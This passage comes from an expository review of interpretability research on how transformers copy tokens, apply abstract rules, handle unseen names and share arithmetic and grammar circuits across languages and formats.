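where W_QK is the matrix it uses to compare queries with keys. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found that in a small trained transformer the product W_QK W_OV has a strong diagonal, so it acts roughly like multiplication by a single number λ. The score is then about λ(x_T · xₜ₋₁). If token vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other, this is λ where the preceding token equals the current one and about 0 elsewhere. With λ = 5, "zib" receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of the attention.

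Nothing in this calculation is specific to "mof" or "zib", so the same weights copy any tokens whose vectors are distinct. The limit that Lippl and Stachenfeld found in additive models does not apply here, because attention multiplies one token's vector by another's.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the models suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of it was only correlational.

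In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found induction heads that copy whole words rather than individual tokens. Models also use these heads to translate single words. When the team removed the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

### Continuing a pattern with new tokens

An ordinary induction head cannot complete the following prompt, which consists of two examples and an unfinished third:

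iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^

The answer is "ks" because the third item always repeats the first (ABA). If the third item had repeated the second (ABB), the answer would be "ixe". Neither "ks" nor "ixe" occurs earlier in the prompt, so there is no previous continuation to copy. The tokens are random, so their meanings don't help either.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models solve this task. The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights completed 95% of such prompts correctly after two examples. Yang and colleagues proposed that it does so in three stages:

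1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third item of each example with the items before it and attend to the identical one. They pass on that item's place in the example, and not which token it is. The stream at the second "iac" and at the second "ptest" therefore receives the same variable, A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third items of the examples and collect these variables. This gives the prediction that the next item is also an A.
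3. In later layers, retrieval heads attend to the token that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it to the output.

The variable works like a pointer in a computer program. It stores the location of the answer, and a later step retrieves the token itself.

To find these heads, the team used activation patching. They paired the prompt above with one that swaps the first two items of every line: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". This second prompt follows ABB, but its correct answer is also "ks". The team copied activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If a copied activation represents the token "ks", the answer stays the same, but if it represents the variable B, the answer changes to "ixe". Because "ixe" is wrong in both original prompts, the patch cannot have produced it by copying over an answer.

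For the retrieval heads, both prompts followed ABA and only the unfinished example differed, "ks ixe" in one and "ixe ks" in the other. Here, copying the variable changes nothing, because it is A in both prompts, while copying the token changes the answer. In each case the team scored a head by how far the patch moved the output:

s = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] after patching − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] before patching.

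As the three stages predict, variables had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers, while tokens had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. The heads' attention patterns also fitted the proposal. When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one stage, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads.

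The outputs of the abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. But a simple classifier trained on these outputs to tell ABA from ABB was more than 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens. So part of each output must represent the variable the same way whatever token fills it.

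The team found all three stages in every model they tested from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and mostly smaller, did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. The stages appeared in the same order in two other tasks, one with letter strings and one with synonyms and antonyms. However, individual heads were partly specialised, and a head that mattered for one verbal relation often did not matter for another.

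The word "variable" may suggest more than these experiments establish. In this task, a model only needs to know whether to copy from the first or the second column, and the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads mostly encoded an item's position within its example. This copying rule works for any token, but it is far from the general ability to manipulate symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

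### Function vectors

The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that Todd, Li and colleagues had identified by a different method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They found that when a prompt shows examples of a task, such as turning words into their opposites, a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task on a prompt without examples, even in ordinary prose.

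*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes how to find these heads. A researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, then shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Replacing the head's output with the stored average may restore the correct answer, and the size of this recovery is the head's score. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the high-scoring heads:

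v = Σₕ average output of head h over prompts for the task.

Averaging over prompts with different words removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. Across the heads of the large Llama model, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between scores averaged this way and scores for symbolic induction. The correlation between symbolic induction and ordinary induction was only 0.11, so the heads that continue a pattern of variables seem to be different from those that copy tokens.

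Function vectors are less general across formats than across words. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and the two vectors were nearly at right angles. Other attention heads did represent the concept similarly in both formats, but they were mostly not the heads that drove the model's answers. A model can therefore contain an abstract representation of a rule and still apply the rule through components tied to the format.

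### Examples strengthen a circuit that already exists

The examples in a prompt might lead a model to build a procedure for the task, or they might only activate one already in its weights. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. Small models are useful here because they need more examples. Gemma's accuracy on ABA prompts was 17% after one example. Its overall accuracy was 93% after four examples and 99% after ten.

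Wessel measured the three stages after one, two, four and ten examples. Largely the same heads carried out the stages at every count, including after one example, when the model was usually wrong. Their effect grew up to eightfold as examples were added.

To test whether this weak circuit could already do the task, Wessel recorded the heads' outputs on prompts with ten examples and copied them into prompts with only one. Accuracy rose from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB. Copying the outputs of an equal number of other heads lowered accuracy slightly.

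Wessel then removed the examples, leaving only a line such as "ks ^ ixe ^". Nothing in such a prompt indicates a rule, and the model gave the ABA answer 1% of the time. Abstraction heads cannot contribute here because they have no completed examples to work on. Copying in the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from an ABA prompt, out of 208 heads in the model, raised the figure to 56%. When the outputs came from an ABB prompt, the model gave the ABB answer 73% of the time, up from 8%.

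In these zero-example tests, the outputs copied from the retrieval heads could have contained the answer itself, because the prompts with ten examples ended in the same two tokens. Copying only those outputs gave 18% for ABA but 43% for ABB, so a copied answer may explain a good part of the ABB result.

To avoid the problem, Wessel ran a control with swapped tokens. It copied only the outputs of the symbolic induction heads, from ten-example prompts that followed the same rule as the new prompt but shared no tokens with it. Any improvement must then come from information about the rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ABA prompts with one example.

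| Model | No patching | Outputs from a prompt with the same tokens | Outputs from a prompt with different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

In Llama, changing the tokens made no difference. This also held without any examples, where patching raised accuracy from near zero to 36% with the same tokens and 39% with different ones. Prompts with different tokens produced 69% of the improvement in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. The symbolic induction heads in these two models therefore seem to combine a general signal for the rule with information about particular tokens.

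Wessel also constructed a function vector for each rule from 29 of Gemma's heads and added it to the stream in prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB, while a random vector of the same length reduced it to almost zero. The function vector contains the rule but not the answer, so the model still has to find the right token. When Wessel switched off the nine retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB. Switching off the seven symbolic induction heads reduced it to 65% for ABA and left it at 89% for ABB. The vector could therefore replace most of the symbolic induction stage, but only if the retrieval heads were active.

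The vector had to be 25 times its natural strength to achieve this. At natural strength, accuracy on ABA was only 2%. The experiment shows what the later heads can do with a strong signal, but it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Wessel concludes that examples of this task mainly amplify a circuit already present in the weights. The patching results support this well for ABA and ABB. For letter strings, Wessel found that the heads in Gemma strengthened in the same way, but did not repeat the patching. Some of the circuit is probably still unknown, since patching all three stages gave 88%, while ten real examples gave 99%. The method finds only components that respond differently to the two rules, so it misses any that both rules need.

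### How separately learned heads fit together

All these circuits depend on heads in different layers using compatible representations. An induction head cannot work if the previous-token head records tokens in a form that the induction head cannot compare with the current token. To study how this compatibility arises, Song and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs.

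Every training sequence had 64 tokens and contained a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice. Some tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segments had 25 tokens. At first the network only learned which tokens were common. This helped on the training distribution but not on the test. After about 2,000 steps it suddenly learned to copy, and it could do so on both kinds of sequence. A network with one layer never learned to copy.

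The two layers became compatible at the same moment. Song and colleagues compared the main directions the first head wrote to with the main directions the second read from. These were at first about as unrelated as in a random network, then quickly aligned. The first head had specialised in position, since it attended to the previous token even in random text. The second matched tokens. Neither operation depends on which tokens are common or how long the repeated segment is, so together they worked on sequences unlike those in training. This required varied data, as in the experiments with regression tasks and Markov chains. When the repeated segments came from a fixed list of fewer than about 740 segments, the network failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps.

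Large models have many previous-token heads and many induction heads. Each pair could in principle have its own private way of exchanging information, but Song and colleagues propose that they all use one small subspace of the residual stream, a limited set of directions. In the ideal case,

V = span(W_OV of each earlier head) = span(W_QKᵀ of each later head),

where the span of a matrix is the set of vectors it can produce. Every earlier head then writes into V and every later head reads from it. With 9 earlier and 7 later heads, about the average number in the models they analysed, private arrangements would require 63 separate matches. With a shared subspace, each of the 16 heads only has to fit V.

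If this is right, heads should be interchangeable. Song and colleagues swapped the W_QK matrices among the induction heads, and the models' predictions on a copying task became only slightly worse. When they used matrices from random other heads instead, the predictions became much worse. They also estimated V from the induction heads and restricted a quarter of all the heads in each model to reading only from it. V had just 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the stream's dimensions in the other models, yet the models still copied nearly as well. When the same heads could read from everything except V, copying largely failed.

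The shared subspace helps explain why circuits can handle combinations of inputs that did not appear in training. A later head can use a token from an earlier head even if that token and that head were never paired in training, as long as the earlier head writes the token into V in the usual form. The evidence comes mainly from copying and a few related tasks, and it is unclear whether more complicated rules also have shared subspaces.

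Induction heads matter most when the words in a task are unusual. Song and colleagues gave open models prompts whose examples sorted words into the categories sport, plant and animal. Removing 50 induction heads had little effect on accuracy. When arbitrary symbols replaced the category names, removing the same heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did. The models could probably rely on what they knew about the ordinary names, but had to infer the meaning of the symbols from the prompt.

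School mathematics problems did not show this contrast. In Llama 2 70B, removing 250 induction heads reduced accuracy from 59% to 1% on the original problems and from 87% to 10% on versions that used unusual symbols as names. Worked solutions reuse earlier results, so a model may need to copy whether or not the names are familiar. With induction heads removed, Llama 3 70B still solved about half of the problems of each kind.

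### Names that training never included

The tokens in the ABA prompts were random, but the models had seen all of them during pretraining. Transformers often fail on tokens they have never seen. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 60 to 75 million weights on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The models had to write out each step before answering. The names in each problem were drawn at random from a fixed list, and another 100 names in the vocabulary never occurred in training.

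All the models did well with familiar names. A standard transformer failed when even one name was new, although it had trained on up to 9,600 others. It tended to leave the new name out of its reasoning or replace it with a familiar one. For example, it might correctly list every fact except the one about the new name, and then answer "no" instead of "yes".

This happens partly because training teaches a model not to produce tokens that are never the right answer. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) had already proved that transformers with very large token vectors do not begin to learn to copy unseen symbols, and that adding one weight per attention head solves this. Lazić and colleagues used a similar remedy called copy attention. It adds heads that pass the original token vectors directly to the output, so attending to a name makes the model more likely to write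 it. With copy attention and 9,600 training names, the model could handle one new name in a problem. With 600 or 2,400 training names, it could do so early in training but later lost the ability. Every version failed when all the names in a problem were new.

Lazić and colleagues traced much of the remaining failure to the vectors of the unused tokens, which become almost identical during training. A transformer gives each token i an output vector Wᵢ, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(φ · Wᵢ), where φ is the final state of the residual stream. If token i is never a correct answer, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ changes its vector to

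Wᵢ ← (1 − ηλ)Wᵢ − η × (average of pᵢφ over the training examples),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. (This λ is unrelated to the strength of the match in an induction head.) The weight decay shrinks every vector a little. The other term pushes unused tokens away from the states that occur in training, and it pushes them all in nearly the same direction. Tokens that do occur as answers receive an additional pull towards the particular states that precede them, which keeps them distinct.

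The team proved that the distance between the vectors of two unused tokens after one step is at most

(1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × (the distance before),

where r is the greatest possible length of φ and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example. As the model improves, p approaches zero. Once p is less than λ/r², every step brings the vectors closer together. If ηλ is 0.0001, for example, and p is negligible, 50,000 steps reduce the distance by more than 99%.

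The proof covers ordinary gradient descent with weight decay. In experiments with AdamW, the more common optimiser for transformers, the vectors became similar even without weight decay, a result that the proof doesn't cover. The shared push could still be the cause, since vectors that all move far in one direction end up pointing the same way even if the distances between them don't change.

These models use the same vectors for input and output, so new names also have similar vectors as inputs. In the earlier calculation for an induction head, a matching token scored 5 and any other token about 0, so the match received about 148 times as much attention as each alternative. If two new names have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 would mean that their vectors point in exactly the same direction), the wrong name scores 4.5, and the right one receives only 1.6 times as much attention. The induction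 head still runs the same algorithm, but its inputs are too similar for it to distinguish them reliably.

Preventing the collapse largely solved the problem. When Lazić and colleagues kept all token vectors at their random starting values, which are nearly at right angles to one another, every model generalised to problems made entirely of new names. Replacing the vectors with new random ones every 100 steps also worked, provided the model had copy attention or enough variety in its training names. When the replacements stopped after 10,000 of 50,000 steps, the standard transformer lost the ability to generalise, but most models with copy attention kept it, even though the unused vectors again reached a similarity of about 0.9. Their attention was probably sharp enough to distinguish names whose vectors differed only slightly. Fixed vectors are impractical for general language models, which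 predicted web text considerably worse with them.

Released models show traces of the same collapse. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model the team examined, with 1 billion weights, the average cosine similarity among these tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 among ordinary tokens. In the three larger models, the average for the reserved tokens was between 0.23 and 0.33. When the team fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps if the names were adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps if they were reserved tokens.

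A new name in ordinary text rarely causes this problem, because a model splits it into familiar pieces. In a smaller experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained models on names up to a fixed number of tokens long. The models handled new names within that limit well, but did worse on names even one token over it, sometimes cutting off the extra token. They had learned to copy names, but not that a name can have any length.

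### How training builds these circuits

Wessel's results show what the examples in a prompt do but not why the weights contain the circuit, so explaining the generalisation requires looking at pretraining. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated this by training transformers with about 90 million weights from scratch on ABA and ABB prompts with one example each.

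One experiment tested whether a network used a variable by averaging its activations at the third item of the example over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. For each new prompt, it then subtracted the average for the prompt's own rule and added the average for the other rule. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this changed the answer to the one the other rule requires. A network that has learned only facts about particular tokens should have a low flip rate.

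The flip rate depended strongly on the variety of the training data. When networks first reached 95% accuracy, their flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens but ten rules instead of two, it was 95%. The networks with few tokens had found a different solution that gave correct answers to new prompts from the same distribution. Their flip rate also rose sharply much later in training, a delay that resembles grokking, although Li and Webb used no weight decay. A far smaller network, with half a million weights, took longer to solve the task with 50 tokens, but its flip rate was 96% as soon as it did. Small networks also skipped the memorising stage in Song and Ye's experiments with division.

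Li and Webb also made some tokens appear only as A and others only as B during training, then reversed these roles in the test. When every token had a fixed role and the vocabulary was small, networks did well on the training distribution but failed on the reversed prompts. With a large vocabulary, they did well on both. A network can easily learn the role of each of 100 tokens, but with thousands of tokens, learning the rule is apparently easier.

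Attention was not essential, since a plain multi-layer perceptron that received the whole prompt at once also reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 tokens, though it took about twice as many steps as the transformer to learn the task. The flip rate shows that such a network represents and uses the rule, but not how the network computes it.

The networks reproduced only part of the circuit in large language models. Their first layer contained abstraction heads much like those Yang and colleagues had found, but the networks applied the rule without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream, and later layers moved the correct one into the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads may form only when the rules are more varied or when there is more uncertainty about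 which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

Some components may also form for reasons unrelated to the task they later perform. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that heads with the matching behaviour of induction heads still formed, though more weakly, when training gave no credit for tokens that an induction head could predict. The experimenters also took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which already had previous-token heads, and inserted it into a model with random weights. The strongest matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and some of the heads whose scores rose were among the strongest matching heads at the end of normal training. Random initial weights may therefore make certain heads better suited to matching, and training may then strengthen those heads once previous-token heads supply useful input. Nobody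 has yet traced the symbolic induction and retrieval heads of a large language model back through pretraining in this way.

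## Circuits shared across languages and formats

Anyone who can work out 44 + 22 can also work out "forty-four plus twenty-two", because only the notation differs. A language model could turn the words into the same internal form as the digits and use the same components for both, or it could have a separate procedure for each. Sharing is not guaranteed, since the function vectors Opiełka and colleagues extracted depended on the format of the question.

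### Sums in digits and in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 open base models, which were pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The models came from six families and had 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The team wrote 2,000 problems that add or subtract two or three numbers of two or three digits each. Every problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words, each time after one solved example in the same format.

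To find the neurons behind an answer, the team paired each problem x with a version x′ in which every plus became a minus and every minus a plus. Let ŷ and ŷ′ be the model's own answers to the two. When the model reads a prompt z, its preference for the first answer is

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z).

The team rescaled this to a score M that is 1 on x and 0 on x′. They then used attribution patching, the linear shortcut for activation patching, on the MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt:

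attribᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and the gradient comes from the run on x′. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it finds the neurons that the model relies on even when it is usually wrong.

The numeric circuit, S, is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits. If S_f is the corresponding set for another format f, then

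overlap = (number of neurons in both S and S_f) / (number in at least one of them),

loading of a problem = sum of attribᵢ over the neurons in S.

Overlap compares whole formats. Loading describes a single problem, and is roughly the share of the model's preference that runs through the numeric circuit.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
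| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also belong to the other, while 0.069 means about 13%. The circuits therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, but most of their neurons differ.

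Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit also solved more of the English problems (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish (r = 0.58) and not statistically significant in Italian (r = 0.47). With only 13 models these figures are rough, and more capable models may simply have both higher overlap and higher accuracy.

Comparisons between problems within one model avoid that difficulty. Correct answers were significantly associated with higher loadings in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. To check that this result did not depend on the linear estimate, de Varda and colleagues copied the activations of the whole numeric circuit from x into the run on x′. This restored more of the preference on problems the model had solved than on those it had not, and the relationship was much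 weaker for random neurons.

When researchers chose problems so that Llama 3.1 8B was 80% accurate in every format, the circuit from any one format predicted success in all the others, so digits had no special status. A circuit built only from numeric problems that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing, but it used a quarter as many problems as the circuit built from correct answers.

All these models had seen number words in pretraining, so the results are about which components handle both formats. They do not show whether a model trained only on sums in digits could have solved sums written in words.

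### Why high loading does not guarantee success

When a problem in words had a very low loading, the model almost always got it wrong. Accuracy rose with loading, but so did the uncertainty about the outcome. If p is the share of correct answers, one can measure this uncertainty in bits as

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If 1% of low-loading problems end in a correct answer, H is 0.08 because failure is nearly certain. If half of the high-loading problems end in a correct answer, H is 1, the same as for a fair coin toss.

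This pattern makes sense if the numeric circuit is necessary but not sufficient. To solve an Italian problem, a model has to read "quarantaquattro" as 44, compute the sum, and write the result in Italian. If the numeric circuit contributes only to the computation, the model can still misread the number or fail to express the answer. Low accuracy also explains part of the asymmetry, because predicting failure on every Italian problem would be right about 93% of the time for the median model.

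For Llama 3.1 8B, the team compared loading with four other predictors. Two were probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to recognise which problems written in digits it would solve. The other two measured the model's confidence. The better of these was the entropy of its probabilities for the first token of the answer, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

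| Share of the variation in correctness | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Answer entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes, but entropy did better than loading in Spanish and Italian, probably because entropy reflects the whole computation. Trouble with reading the words, adding the numbers or phrasing the answer can each make the model less certain of its first token, whereas loading mainly measures whether one set of neurons took part. The models did worst in these two languages, and more of their failures there probably arose outside the numeric circuit.

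None of the five predictors measured how hard a problem was. Sums of two short numbers may engage the numeric circuit more strongly and also be easier in any format, which would explain some of the correlation.

### Features that several languages share

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined one of the company's production models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in more detail. They approximated its MLP layers with a second network of 30 million features. Few of these features are active at any one time, and many have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, the team traced which features influenced which others and the output, then tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the original model.

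One set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The diagrams had three parts, for the operation (finding an opposite), the word to which it applies, and the output language. Of the 27 features that the team grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, although only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately:

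- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for the size of "small" with features for the heat of "hot", again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features for the prompt's language with those for another, and the model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

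These swaps are better evidence of a shared circuit than a list of common features, because features from an English prompt had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. The first swap required six times the features' natural strength, but it began to work at about four times in all three languages.

The team also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more often. Features overlapped more across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. English still had a special position, since the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages.

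These diagrams are incomplete. The method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so in the French example it could not trace an important link between "opposite" and "large" that worked by changing where attention heads attended.

Models can develop shared middle layers even when their training data isn't mostly English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports such layers in a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In the study's models, circuits for determiners (words like "the") remained largely language-specific, which is unsurprising because languages use determiners differently and some have no articles.

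In grammar, too, sharing depends on whether two languages require the same operation. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied how models match a verb to its subject, as in "I walk" and "she walks". They covered 29 languages and six open models. Each prompt named a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to supply the verb's ending. The team copied the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another. If Δ is the logit of the ending that fits the first pronoun minus the logit of the ending that fits the second, a head's score is

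(Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ on the first prompt − Δ before patching).

A score of 1 means that this head alone fully restores the preference for the first ending. The scores of all heads together map the circuit, and the team compared these maps between languages within the same model.

The maps were similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject. To include languages such as Chinese, whose verbs do not change, Gidi and colleagues used a simpler score based only on the logit of the correct form. The maps for these languages resembled the others much less. If the overlap came only from the common prompt template, it should have been just as large for Chinese. English verbs change only in the third person singular, and in those cases the English map was closer to the maps of the conjugating languages. The attention heads that two languages shared also attended to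 similar parts of the prompt.

The prompts resembled entries in a grammar book, and the analysis included only problems that the models solved, so it provides little evidence about ordinary sentences or failures. However, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also reports shared mechanisms for several syntactic phenomena in fifteen languages and four models. Shared circuits could help explain why refusals trained in English also appeared in Slovenian, although none of these experiments examined refusals.

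### One addition circuit in many kinds of text

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other computes the last digit using a kind of lookup table, in which one feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature, for 6 and 9, active in texts that contain no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which a period began at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's year, 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with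 the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, features for "4 + 5" promoted the answer 9, but they also activated later features that led to 27. Other features representing the type of expression helped determine which result the model gave.

Before the addition circuit can help, the model has to recognise that the text calls for addition and select the right numbers. Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how it does this for journals or astronomical tables. They describe their examples as proofs that such mechanisms exist, so it is unclear how much of the model's arithmetic works this way.

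### A bag of heuristics or a trigonometric algorithm

Researchers disagree about whether such a circuit counts as an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising every sum or applying one coherent procedure. They studied four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights and found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Each of these neurons tended to respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and many directly promoted the matching answers.

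An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Switching off neurons whose patterns applied to a given problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns did not apply. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the matching problems from about 95% to 66% on average, so other heuristics could often compensate.

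Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more applicable heuristics than those it got right, but together these heuristics promoted the correct answer less strongly. In one model whose training history is public, the heuristics accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from the earliest stage at which it could do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism, in the way that a general circuit replaces memorised answers in grokking.

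A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a single algorithm for two of the same models and a close relative of a third. They described the internal representation of a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. This is a straight line combined with four circles, which they call a generalised helix. Position on the circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and position on the circle with T = 2 tells odd from even. According to their account, attention heads bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers combine them into the helix of the sum, and later MLP layers turn this into the answer. The combining step would use the same rotations as the small networks that learned modular addition.

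Researchers tested whether the model used the helix by running it on the wrong first number and then inserting an activation for the right one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the real activation raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 8.34. An activation reconstructed from the helix alone raised it by up to 7.21, compared with at most 3.09 for one reconstructed from a polynomial curve with as many terms.

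Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the multiplication of sines and cosines that the algorithm requires. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They acknowledge that the algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses together.

### How many small rules can generalise

Whether a collection of heuristics fails on new problems depends on what each rule covers and how the model combines the rules. Neurons add to the logits of possible answers, and adding to an answer's logit multiplies its probability before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. An answer therefore does best if it satisfies many rules at once.

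Suppose a model chooses among the numbers from 0 to 199, and only two rules respond to 36 + 59. One adds 5 to the logit of every number ending in 5, and the other adds 5 to every number from 88 to 97. Only 95 receives both. Its probability is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 28e⁵ + 171) ≈ 84%,

because 28 other numbers satisfy one rule and 171 satisfy neither. If each rule added 8 instead, the probability would be 99%. Neither rule mentions this particular sum, so the model can answer correctly without having seen it.

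Learning such rules also takes far fewer examples than memorising every sum. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so each entry in a table of last digits covers 100 problems. A model can learn the entry from some of these problems and apply it to the rest.

The individual rules do not have to be reliable. If nine rules each favour the correct one of two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With 101 such rules, the majority is almost never wrong. This advantage shrinks if the rules tend to fail on the same problems, as they might when an unfamiliar format distorts the representation they all use.

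The range of such rules can still be limited. A rule for last digits works for numbers of any length, but a rule that promotes results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with larger results. A person who adds column by column and carries has no such limit. For transfer between formats, it matters more whether the rules respond only to digits or to an internal representation of the number. A model with only digit rules would need a second set for words, while a model whose rules respond to the internal representation would only have to convert words into it.

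### Months, weekdays and the same 28 neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by adding numbers. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and could have moved six steps around it.

The main evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. Inserting the representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. These insertions produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the opposite direction, inserting the representation from a question about August into an unrelated sum made the model output 14, or occasionally 114, but never a month.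 Similar swaps worked for weekdays and hours, though less reliably in some cases.

Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons of one MLP layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 16 neurons that mattered most for months and the 15 that mattered most for weekdays were all among the 28.

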